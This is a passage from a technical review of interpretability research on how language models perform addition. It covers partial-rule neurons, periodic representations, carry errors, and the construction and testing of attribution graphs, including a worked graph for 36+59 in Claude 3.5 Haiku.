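Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons using a hand-written list of rule types, including ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands. For a rule that covers 5,000 pairs of operands, for example, they took the 5,000 pairs with the neuron's strongest responses and measured the share that the rule covers. For rules about the result, they first weighted each response by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of these pairs, and 91% of the important neurons met this threshold for at least one rule.

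The threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. A neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first operand is even". The 91% figure also depends on the list of rules, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this list reflects patterns people find easy to recognise.

Their ablations provide stronger evidence. When they removed all neurons that follow one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. They then chose neurons for each problem, using only the rules that cover it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

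The rules therefore predict fairly well which neurons matter for which problems. But they may not fully describe what those neurons do, because an ablation removes a neuron's entire output, including any part the rule doesn't cover.

### Adding one digit at a time

The evidence for both accounts comes mainly from models that produce a short sum as a single token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, which produces one digit at a time, adds three 10-digit numbers. Each digit depends on the total of its column and the carry from the columns to its right. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the columns total 5, 14 and 11 from left to right. The carry into the hundreds column is 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

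Wen and colleagues define a continuous version of the carry, the carry potential, by dividing the column totals to the right by 10, 100 and so on. In the example, it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the actual carry, 1. They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some error and then rounds its estimate down. A small error makes no difference at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. The probability of a carry error is then

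P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, σ is the standard deviation of the model's estimation error, and Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The value that best fits Qwen3-4B's errors is about σ = 0.05. This implies an error probability of about 34% at a carry potential of 1.98, 2% at 1.9 and practically zero at 1.5. The curve accounts for 80% of the variation in the measured error rates. With five addends instead of three, σ rises to about 0.25, and hardly any carry potential is safe.

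In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each possible output digit, and those for wrong answers tend to lie between neighbouring clusters. At the fifth digit, 657 of the 705 errors (93%) were off by one.

Wen and colleagues also pushed activations from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5, or the other way, until the model's answer changed. Of the four examples they describe in detail, the two near a boundary needed a smaller push. The experiment reveals little about how the model computes the carry, because they pushed the activations just before the output, where moving towards the cluster for 5 should favour 5 whatever the earlier layers did.

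The study's evidence on the two accounts is mixed. The clusters for 0 and 9 lie far apart, although the two digits would be neighbours on a dial with a period of 10. But the clusters describe the last layer, where the vectors have to match output tokens, and a model could use dials earlier. GPT-J also appears to convert its helix into logits in its later MLPs. The continuous estimate of the carry could still come from many separate partial rules. A group of neurons with overlapping ranges could produce it, because the number of active neurons would rise gradually with the carry potential.

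### One computation at two levels?

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that models also use a core of rule-following neurons for word problems and code. It describes the geometric account as an alternative to partial rules, but the two accounts could, to some extent, be describing the same neurons. If a neuron's input is a wave with a period of 10 in a + b, the neuron responds most strongly to sums with one particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a rule about that digit. A wave with a period of 100 changes slowly, so a neuron with that input would appear to respond to a range of sums.

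The two groups also measured different stages of the same process in GPT-J, the only model in which both examined individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons' responses, after the MLP's nonlinear step had flattened most low values and left the peaks. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

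The accounts differ on how the neurons' contributions combine. In the periodic account, the middle layers build a representation of the sum and the later layers read the answer from it. If the model relies on partial rules, each neuron can influence the answer independently, and the model never needs to represent the sum as a whole. GPT-J's helix for a + b supports the periodic account but isn't decisive, because many neurons with separate rules about the range and remainder of the sum would also leave a pattern in the residual stream that a helix could fit.

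Changing the model's representation of the sum during a run would be a better test. Once the model has represented the sum as 75, a researcher could rotate the parts with periods of 2, 5 and 10 by one step each and leave everything else unchanged. If the later layers read the sum from these angles, the answer should become 76, and the same rotation should add 1 to the answer for nearly every other pair of operands. If separate rules produce the answer, the rotation should have little effect or work only for some pairs.

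Comparing the two descriptions on equal terms would also help. Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves preserve about 75% of the accuracy that the same neurons provide. Replacing each neuron's response with its rule's prediction, on the same model and sums, would produce a comparable figure for partial rules.

The procedure a model uses for addition would affect how an auditor has to test it. If the model uses one representation of the sum for all operands, tests on some operands provide good evidence about others in the same range. If it uses many separate rules, it may fail on operands whose rules are weak, so an auditor would have to sample the whole range much more densely.

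### What wrong answers can reveal

If a model answers 27 + 48 with 65 or 85, the last digit is right but the answer is off by 10. The periodic account predicts this kind of error when the magnitude estimate is poor, because 65 and 85 fall on the same mark as 75 on the dial with a period of 10. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Using larger operands, Zhou and colleagues found that the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and in all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

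A forgotten carry would also turn 75 into 65. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this explanation for GPT-J. If it were right, answers that are 10 too low would come disproportionately from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but they don't. GPT-J is slightly biased toward smaller numbers in general, which may explain why its answers are more often too low than too high.

A near miss, such as 74 or 76 instead of 75, has the wrong last digit but roughly the right magnitude, which suggests that the model has weak information about remainders. GPT-2-XL made this kind of error when Zhou and colleagues removed the short waves from attention and when they trained it from scratch.

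Partial rules could produce either kind of error, depending on whether the rules about ranges or those about remainders are weak for the given operands. But the account does predict more frequent errors where the matching neurons give the correct answer little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and found that total support was slightly lower for the wrong ones. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of matching neurons does not explain the errors.

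Qwen3-4B produces numbers one digit at a time, so a wrong carry into the tens column makes its total wrong by 10, and a wrong carry into the hundreds column makes it wrong by 100. An answer that is 10 too low would therefore suggest a missed carry in Qwen3-4B but a poor magnitude estimate in GPT-J. An auditor has to know how a model splits numbers into tokens before interpreting its errors.

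## How an attribution graph is built

Operand plots show how a neuron behaves over thousands of sums. An auditor who doubts a single number wants to know how the model arrived at it, and an attribution graph is an attempt to show this for one prompt. Its nodes include the input tokens, the features active on the prompt and the candidate answers. Its edges show how strongly each node raises or lowers a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. They tried it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs, replace the MLPs with it, correct its errors on the chosen prompt, calculate the effects between its features, and discard the effects that barely matter.

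### A second network that imitates the MLPs

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), an established tool for separating these concepts, rebuilds a vector of activations from a small number of features. This shows what information is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turned one vector into another. A transcoder instead takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation.

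Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer l reads and mₗ is that MLP's output, the feature activations fₗ and the reconstructed output m̂ₗ are

fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

m̂ₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ

The encoder matrix Eₗ determines what the features of layer l respond to. The decoder matrix Dₖ→ₗ determines what the features of layer k add to the MLP output at layer l. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

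Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖m̂ₗ − mₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × fₗ,ᵢ)

tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so every clearly active feature adds about λ to the sparsity loss, however strong its activation. The loss is therefore roughly λ times the number of active features. ‖Dᵢ‖ is the norm of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could reduce the loss by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors, while leaving just as many features active.

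The two losses conflict because more active features improve the reconstruction but crowd the graph. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model of the kind an auditor would face, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%.

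Training the transcoder also takes a lot of compute, though it is done only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for a larger CLT on the 9-billion-parameter version. Training requires the model's internal activations, so an outside auditor of a closed model would have to get either the activations or a finished transcoder from the developer.

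### Putting it in place of the MLPs

Once a CLT is trained, researchers can build a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstruction replaces every MLP output while attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were short extracts of varied text on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, a selection meant to exclude trivial predictions. Agreement would probably be higher on text where the original is more confident. Still, an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so moderate errors in each layer can add up to a different prediction.

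The substitute's output differs from the original's too often for it to explain any single answer reliably. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and token position, they subtract the reconstructed MLP output from the real one and add the difference to the reconstruction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the model's rescaling steps at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each position takes from the earlier ones.

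The local replacement model exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. A transcoder whose features were never active would match just as well, because the constants would supply every MLP output.

### What an edge measures

The graph has a node for each input token's embedding (its starting vector), each active feature at each position, each error constant, and each likely output token. The error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the transcoder accounts for them.

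The edge from feature s to a later node t is the feature's activation times a virtual weight:

edge(s→t) = fₛ × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σₖ dₛ,ₖᵀ Jₖ eₜ

Here dₛ,ₖ is the vector that s writes at layer k, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. Jₖ combines all the linear routes between the two nodes. A route can stay in the residual stream at one position, or pass through attention heads that carry the vector to another position, scaled by their frozen attention values. Calculating a target node's incoming edges takes one backward pass.

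Suppose a feature for sums ending in 5 has three incoming edges. The first comes from a feature with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. A second feature contributes 0.9, and an error node contributes −0.3. The input to the target feature's JumpReLU is then 1.8, and if the threshold is 1.0, its activation is also 1.8. The edges add up exactly to the input because the local replacement model has no other nonlinear steps between features. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, and attention and rescaling are frozen, which leaves only sums and multiplications by fixed numbers.

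This additivity holds only for one state of the model. If the first feature were inactive, the total would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the target would fall from 1.8 to 0 rather than to 0.6. On another prompt, a head might give the same position an attention value of 0.1 instead of 0.4, which would reduce any edge that runs only through that head to a quarter of its weight. The rescaling factors, the error constants and the set of active features would change too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a function closely around one point and can diverge from it further away.

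The part of an edge that runs through the residual stream alone has the same weight on every prompt, so in principle researchers could read a general mechanism from these weights without choosing a prompt. But nearly all pairs of features have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model's addition graphs, many of the largest positive weights belonged to pairs that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each connection by how often both features are active, or by studying only features active in a narrow domain such as two-digit addition.

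### Influence, and two scores for a graph

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, with targets as rows and sources as columns, the influence of each node on each other node is

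B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on, and the strength of a path is the product of its shares. A node's influence on the answer is its entry in the row of B that belongs to the answer's logit. If the graph includes several candidate answers, the rows are averages weighted by the candidates' probabilities.

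A graph with four nodes is small enough to work through by hand.

| From | To | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Feature | 0.75 |
| Error | Feature | 0.25 |
| Feature | Logit | 0.8 |
| Embedding | Logit | 0.2 |

The feature's influence on the logit is 0.8. The embedding reaches the logit directly (0.2) and through the feature (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), so its influence is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The error reaches the logit only through the feature, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

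The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from embeddings rather than errors. In this graph it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The completeness score is less strict. It measures the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or embeddings, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence. That share is 100% for the logit and 75% for the feature. With weights of 1 for the logit and 0.8 for the feature, the completeness score is (1 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.89. If a program also counted the embedding and the error node as fully explained because they have no inputs, it would report 0.93. Scores from different software are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

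The completeness and replacement scores diverge when a graph contains long chains. If an embedding acts on the logit through five features in a row, and each feature gets 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is about 0.92, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the embedding. This is one reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to per-layer ones, whose features each write to the output of a single MLP. When a model repeats or amplifies the same information over several layers, a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at each step, while a CLT can use one feature throughout. On one analogy prompt, the average path from embedding to logit had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. On another prompt, completeness was almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.80), but the replacement score was 0.37 for the per-layer version and 0.61 for the CLT.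 The shorter paths can be misleading, because the original model may perform the steps that the CLT skips.

Neither score distinguishes nodes that helped the answer from nodes that hindered it. Inputs of +5 and −4 get shares of 0.56 and 0.44, although the second nearly cancels the first. Both scores come from the graph itself, so they measure how much of the computation the transcoder covers, not whether the graph matches how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

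### Pruning

By default, the pruning program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues explain that scoring a pruned graph involves adding each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. If the only feature in the four-node graph were removed, 80% of the logit's input would come from an error node, and the replacement score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

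Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, on which the model has to complete an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but over 40% of the smaller graph's weighted inputs come from errors or nodes that have been removed. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand. An auditor would need to know the thresholds before drawing conclusions from a node's absence.

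### Naming the features

The features in a pruned graph are identified only by number, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Ameisen and colleagues look at the texts on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are harder to label.

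The researchers then group features that play the same role on the prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so they merge the three features into one "supernode". The paper's simplified diagrams show these groups and leave out parts of the graph that the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem".

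Grouping is necessary because transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs made this worse because their features were even more specific. Two prompts that the model handles in the same way can therefore produce graphs with different features.

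Automation has only partly helped with labeling and grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but found human labels more reliable, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question how well language models can interpret a whole graph. Label quality matters as much as the mathematics in an audit, because interpreting the calculated edges depends on the labels. Labels are easiest to check in arithmetic, where a feature's operand plot quickly reveals a wrong one.

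Some graphs have few features to label. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training. Badly scanned tables or unusual number formats might cause the same problem, though this would need testing.

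The graphs show only active features. If a model gives a number because something suppressed its usual "can't answer" response, the features behind that response do not appear unless the researcher adds them. One way to find them is to compare the graph with one for a similar prompt on which they are active.

### Why a head attended where it did

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it means the graph shows what information moved from one position to another without showing why the attention head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced its answer, B, to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that option B was correct. Similarly, a graph for an invoice question could show that the model copied a figure from the "net" line but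 not why it chose that line over "gross".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part four months later. Before normalisation, the attention score between two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the vector at the position that is looking for information (the query), x_k is the vector at the position it might take it from (the key), and W is a fixed matrix for each head. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. With two active features on each side, there are four such terms, and the largest ones show which pairs drew the head's attention.

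The researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and compute edges only between neighbouring layers. Each head's contribution to an edge is then a single term. However, this version has no transcoders to bridge the MLPs, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may be even more specific to the prompt.

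On the multiple-choice question, the attention heads that led the model to answer B responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. Error nodes hid most of the earlier step, in which the model recognises 1945 as correct.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 is replaced with a 6. They found no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum and then compares it with 23. Some attention heads attend from the 23 to the second operand when the two are consistent, and others do so when they are not. These heads seem to check whether the operand matches a feature active at the 23, "numbers separated by an interval of 5". The evidence for this is observational. The researchers flipped the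 model's answer by altering the inputs to the same heads, but in a question about the colour of bananas. If the finding holds for other sums, a model may use different mechanisms to check an invoice total and to calculate it, and an auditor would have to examine the two separately.

The method explains the score for each position, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on how its score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for the other positions, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why the head ignored a particular position.

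### Tools for open models

Anthropic has published graphs for Claude, but outsiders cannot produce their own without access to the model's activations. They can produce graphs for some open models with Circuit Tracer, a library released by participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme. By mid-2025 it supported Gemma-2-2B, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B. Users can run it on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything, and they had generated more than 7,000 graphs there when Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review. The research group EleutherAI released a separate library, Attribute. The three models Circuit Tracer supported are far smaller than the ones in most commercial use, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the behaviours found in them as often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

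The review also reports that, on GPT-2, CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders of the same total size, though not dramatically. A closer imitation of the model did not always produce a more complete graph. Further training one set of per-layer transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's reduced the KL divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. An auditor who sees only one of these figures could therefore misjudge the other.

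Researchers at Goodfire used CLTs to re-examine how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had traced this ability to a few attention heads and late MLPs. The CLT split the MLPs' computation into many features that each follow a partial rule. One feature is active only when the last two digits of the start year are close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers and suppresses those below 11. Others promote large numbers whatever the start year, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another promotes even numbers after an odd start year, which has no obvious use in this task.

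Some of these features may be narrow because of the transcoder. The sparsity loss favors having few features active per prompt, which can be achieved with a separate feature for each kind of input. Lindsey and colleagues suspect a similar effect in addition, where graphs show features for particular combinations of digits but not the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. They say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because the training preserves information but not the arrangement of the numbers in space. Partial rules in an attribution graph are therefore weaker evidence for the partial-rules account than they seem.

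### Graphs of plain neurons

If neurons were interpretable enough, researchers could build the graph from them without training a transcoder. The graph would also have no error nodes, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of this in which they set weakly active neurons to zero. This version did substantially worse than either type of transcoder on all their measures, though they still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

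*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and uses this to trace circuits through neurons with gradients. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because this one compares neurons with SAEs and the other compares them with transcoders.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now argues that most of the apparent mixtures have a common theme that researchers overlooked. For example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, he explains many of the remaining mixtures as offshoots of one original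 meaning. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The sampling margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

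Replies to the essay focus on that definition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers it too loose and thinks several of the examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to the thezvi blog, the essay is a solid contribution with some overstated conclusions, and the 1.7% and 90% figures should not be treated as a like-for-like improvement. Others were far more enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in the history of science. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, is hopeful but accepts that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. Cammarata himself calls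 the essay a working hypothesis, and the detailed technical paper has yet to appear.

The figures are similar to the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues found for the important arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B, and have the same weakness. As Nanda points out in the Hindustan Times article, understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. To explain a sum, an auditor would also need to know how strongly each neuron acted and how the neurons' effects combined.

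## An attribution graph of 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They included the prefix "calc:" because their 18-layer research model adds much better with it, though Haiku doesn't need it. The example is favourable because it comes from the simplest kind of arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the same method on many other tasks, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

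### From the operands to 95

To label the features, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and drew an operand plot for each feature active at the equals sign. Two other plots show which numbers a feature promotes as answers and which number tokens activate it. Within this range, the operand plot describes the feature's behaviour completely, so researchers don't have to guess its meaning from samples of text.

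In the table, an underscore stands for any digit and a tilde means "approximately".

| Feature type | Pattern in the operand plot | Last-digit path | Medium- and low-precision paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none (active at the operands) | _6, _9 | 36, ~30, ~59 |
| Add | horizontal or vertical stripes | add _9 | add ~57 |
| Lookup table | points, often repeated or smeared | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60, ~40 + ~50 |
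| Sum | diagonals | sum = _5 | sum ~92 |

The input features describe each operand separately. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens. An add feature there responds to a property of one operand, such as a last digit of 9. A lookup table feature responds only when both operands meet its conditions. A sum feature responds to a property of the total, whichever operands produce it.

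The last-digit path determines that the answer ends in 5. The other two paths, which use ranges of different widths, place it around 92. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. The paths combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

Ameisen and colleagues also found features that are active on most of the 10,000 prompts and others with mixed patterns and less influence on the answer. The ranges in the approximate features are 2 to 50 wide. A few features respond to how a number is written, for example to numbers that start with 51, but they matter little for this sum.

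### Why the model needs an intermediate step

A feature that detects sums ending in 5 cannot read its answer directly from the input features. To see why, suppose that a feature at the equals sign receives one contribution from each operand:

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b)

Here h is the input to the feature's JumpReLU, and p can absorb any constant. If the feature is to detect a total of 5, it has to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

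h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the threshold is 1 and both inputs on the left are 1.2, the two on the right add to 2.4, so at least one of them is also above the threshold. The feature would therefore be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose totals are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In general, a feature active on x + y and z + w must also be active on x + w or z + y.

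Under this constraint, a feature could still detect totals above 90 in one step, because larger operands push its input higher, but it could not single out one exact total or one last digit.

A lookup feature avoids the problem by responding to a particular combination. If p is 1 when the first operand ends in 6, q is 1 when the second ends in 9, and both are otherwise 0, a feature that activates when p + q exceeds 1.5 is active on 36 + 59 but not on 36 + 58 or 35 + 59. A later feature can detect any sum ending in 5 by adding up the outputs of the lookup features for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

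Haiku's _6 + _9 feature is slightly more complicated because it responds to the two digits in either order. If it read only from the input features, the same constraint would force it to be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9 as well. It probably depends on an earlier step at the equals sign, which the add features could provide.

The derivation assumes that attention treats all four sums alike. It holds for the model's own neurons as well as for transcoder features, since both apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. So the model needs some intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to be a table of digits. The MLPs in the periodic account would also need an intermediate step to combine two angles.

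### Suppressing parts of the graph

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. They write that they set each group to the negative of its original value, although one chart's caption gives a factor of −2. They kept the attention patterns fixed.

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| _6 (first operand) | Last-digit path weakens, magnitude path stays mostly intact; answer becomes 98 |
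| _9 (second operand) | Last-digit path weakens, magnitude path stays mostly intact; answer becomes 91 |
| ~30 or ~59 | Low-precision lookup features and sum ~92 weaken, last-digit path stays intact |
| _6 + _9 | Support spreads over a range of about 5 numbers |
| sum = _95 | Support spreads over a wider band |

Some of these effects were almost certain to appear, because suppressing _6 with attention fixed nearly always weakens the features that take direct input from it. The later changes, in the sum features and the answer, are better evidence that the paths exist in the model and operate largely separately.

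Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into digits such as the 8 in the answer 98. The tens digit is unchanged and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, so it may look as if the model lost the 6 and used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing _9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but they report that the model gave 91.

The two results support the claim that these features determine the last digit and have little effect on the tens digit. They don't show what the model computes when the features are inactive. Suppression makes the features' activations negative, which never happens in normal use, so it puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce. The last digit it then outputs may be an artifact of that state.

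### From one sum to all two-digit sums

To find out whether the same structure covers other sums, Ameisen and colleagues turned to the residual-stream weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. If feature s writes the vector dₛ,ₖ at layer k, and eₜ is the encoder vector of a later feature t, the weight between them is

V(s→t) = Σₖ dₛ,ₖᵀ eₜ

For general text, they correct for large weights between features that are never active together:

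adjusted weight = V(s→t) × E[fₛ fₜ] / E[fₜ]

where f is a feature's activation and E is the average over many tokens. Pairs that never occur together get a value of zero. The correction has its own faults. Some pairs with a tiny weight end up near the top because they are so often active together. And if one feature always prevents another from activating, the pair never occurs together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

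For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used the simpler remedy of keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense when they compared the operand plots of the features at each end. Add features feed lookup features, which feed sum features. For example, the feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for _6 + _9 and 7 + 8.

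The graph also contains shortcuts, in which the _6 + _9 feature directly promotes answers ending in 5 and low-precision features directly promote answers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers. These features resemble the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons, but the graph also shows how one rule feeds another.

The 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may be why it answered 98.6% of the prompts correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku. They published the connections among 2,931 of the model's addition features.

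The evidence for the general account of how the model adds is weaker than the evidence for the graph of 36 + 59. The weights leave out attention, so they do not show how the operands reach the equals sign. The suppression experiments on plain sums cover only 36 + 59, and the evidence for the other 9,999 prompts is that the connections and operand plots are consistent with each other. An auditor who wanted to rely on the general account would have to repeat the experiments on a sample of other sums.

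### Mistakes in the labels

Before they had the operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features in the usual way, by reading the texts on which each was most active, and made many mistakes. For example, they mistook the _6 + _9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came right after the point where the feature was active.

Both labels fit every sum on which the feature is active, but they describe different functions. Of the 10,000 pairs of operands, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and only 200 combine a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9. A researcher who relied on the wrong label would expect the feature to be active on 47 + 38, but it isn't. The operand plot makes the error easy to see because it includes the sums on which the feature is inactive.

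They also had trouble distinguishing low-precision features whose ranges differed in width. Some features seemed to respond to just a few inputs only because those inputs were very common in the sample texts.

Few other domains allow a complete check of this kind. Nobody can list every possible input for features that concern refusals or unknown names, for example, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the confusion to be worse there. The same applies to most of an invoice prompt, since an auditor can plot a feature's response to every pair of two-digit operands but not to every possible table heading.

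### The same features in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues read the texts on which the _6 + _9 feature was most active and found that Haiku also uses it in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, earlier periods last 38 or 39 minutes and the current one starts at minute 6. The feature is active just before the end time, which the model predicts will be minute 45. In the table of monthly costs, the feature is presumably active because the thousands add up to roughly 26 + 9.

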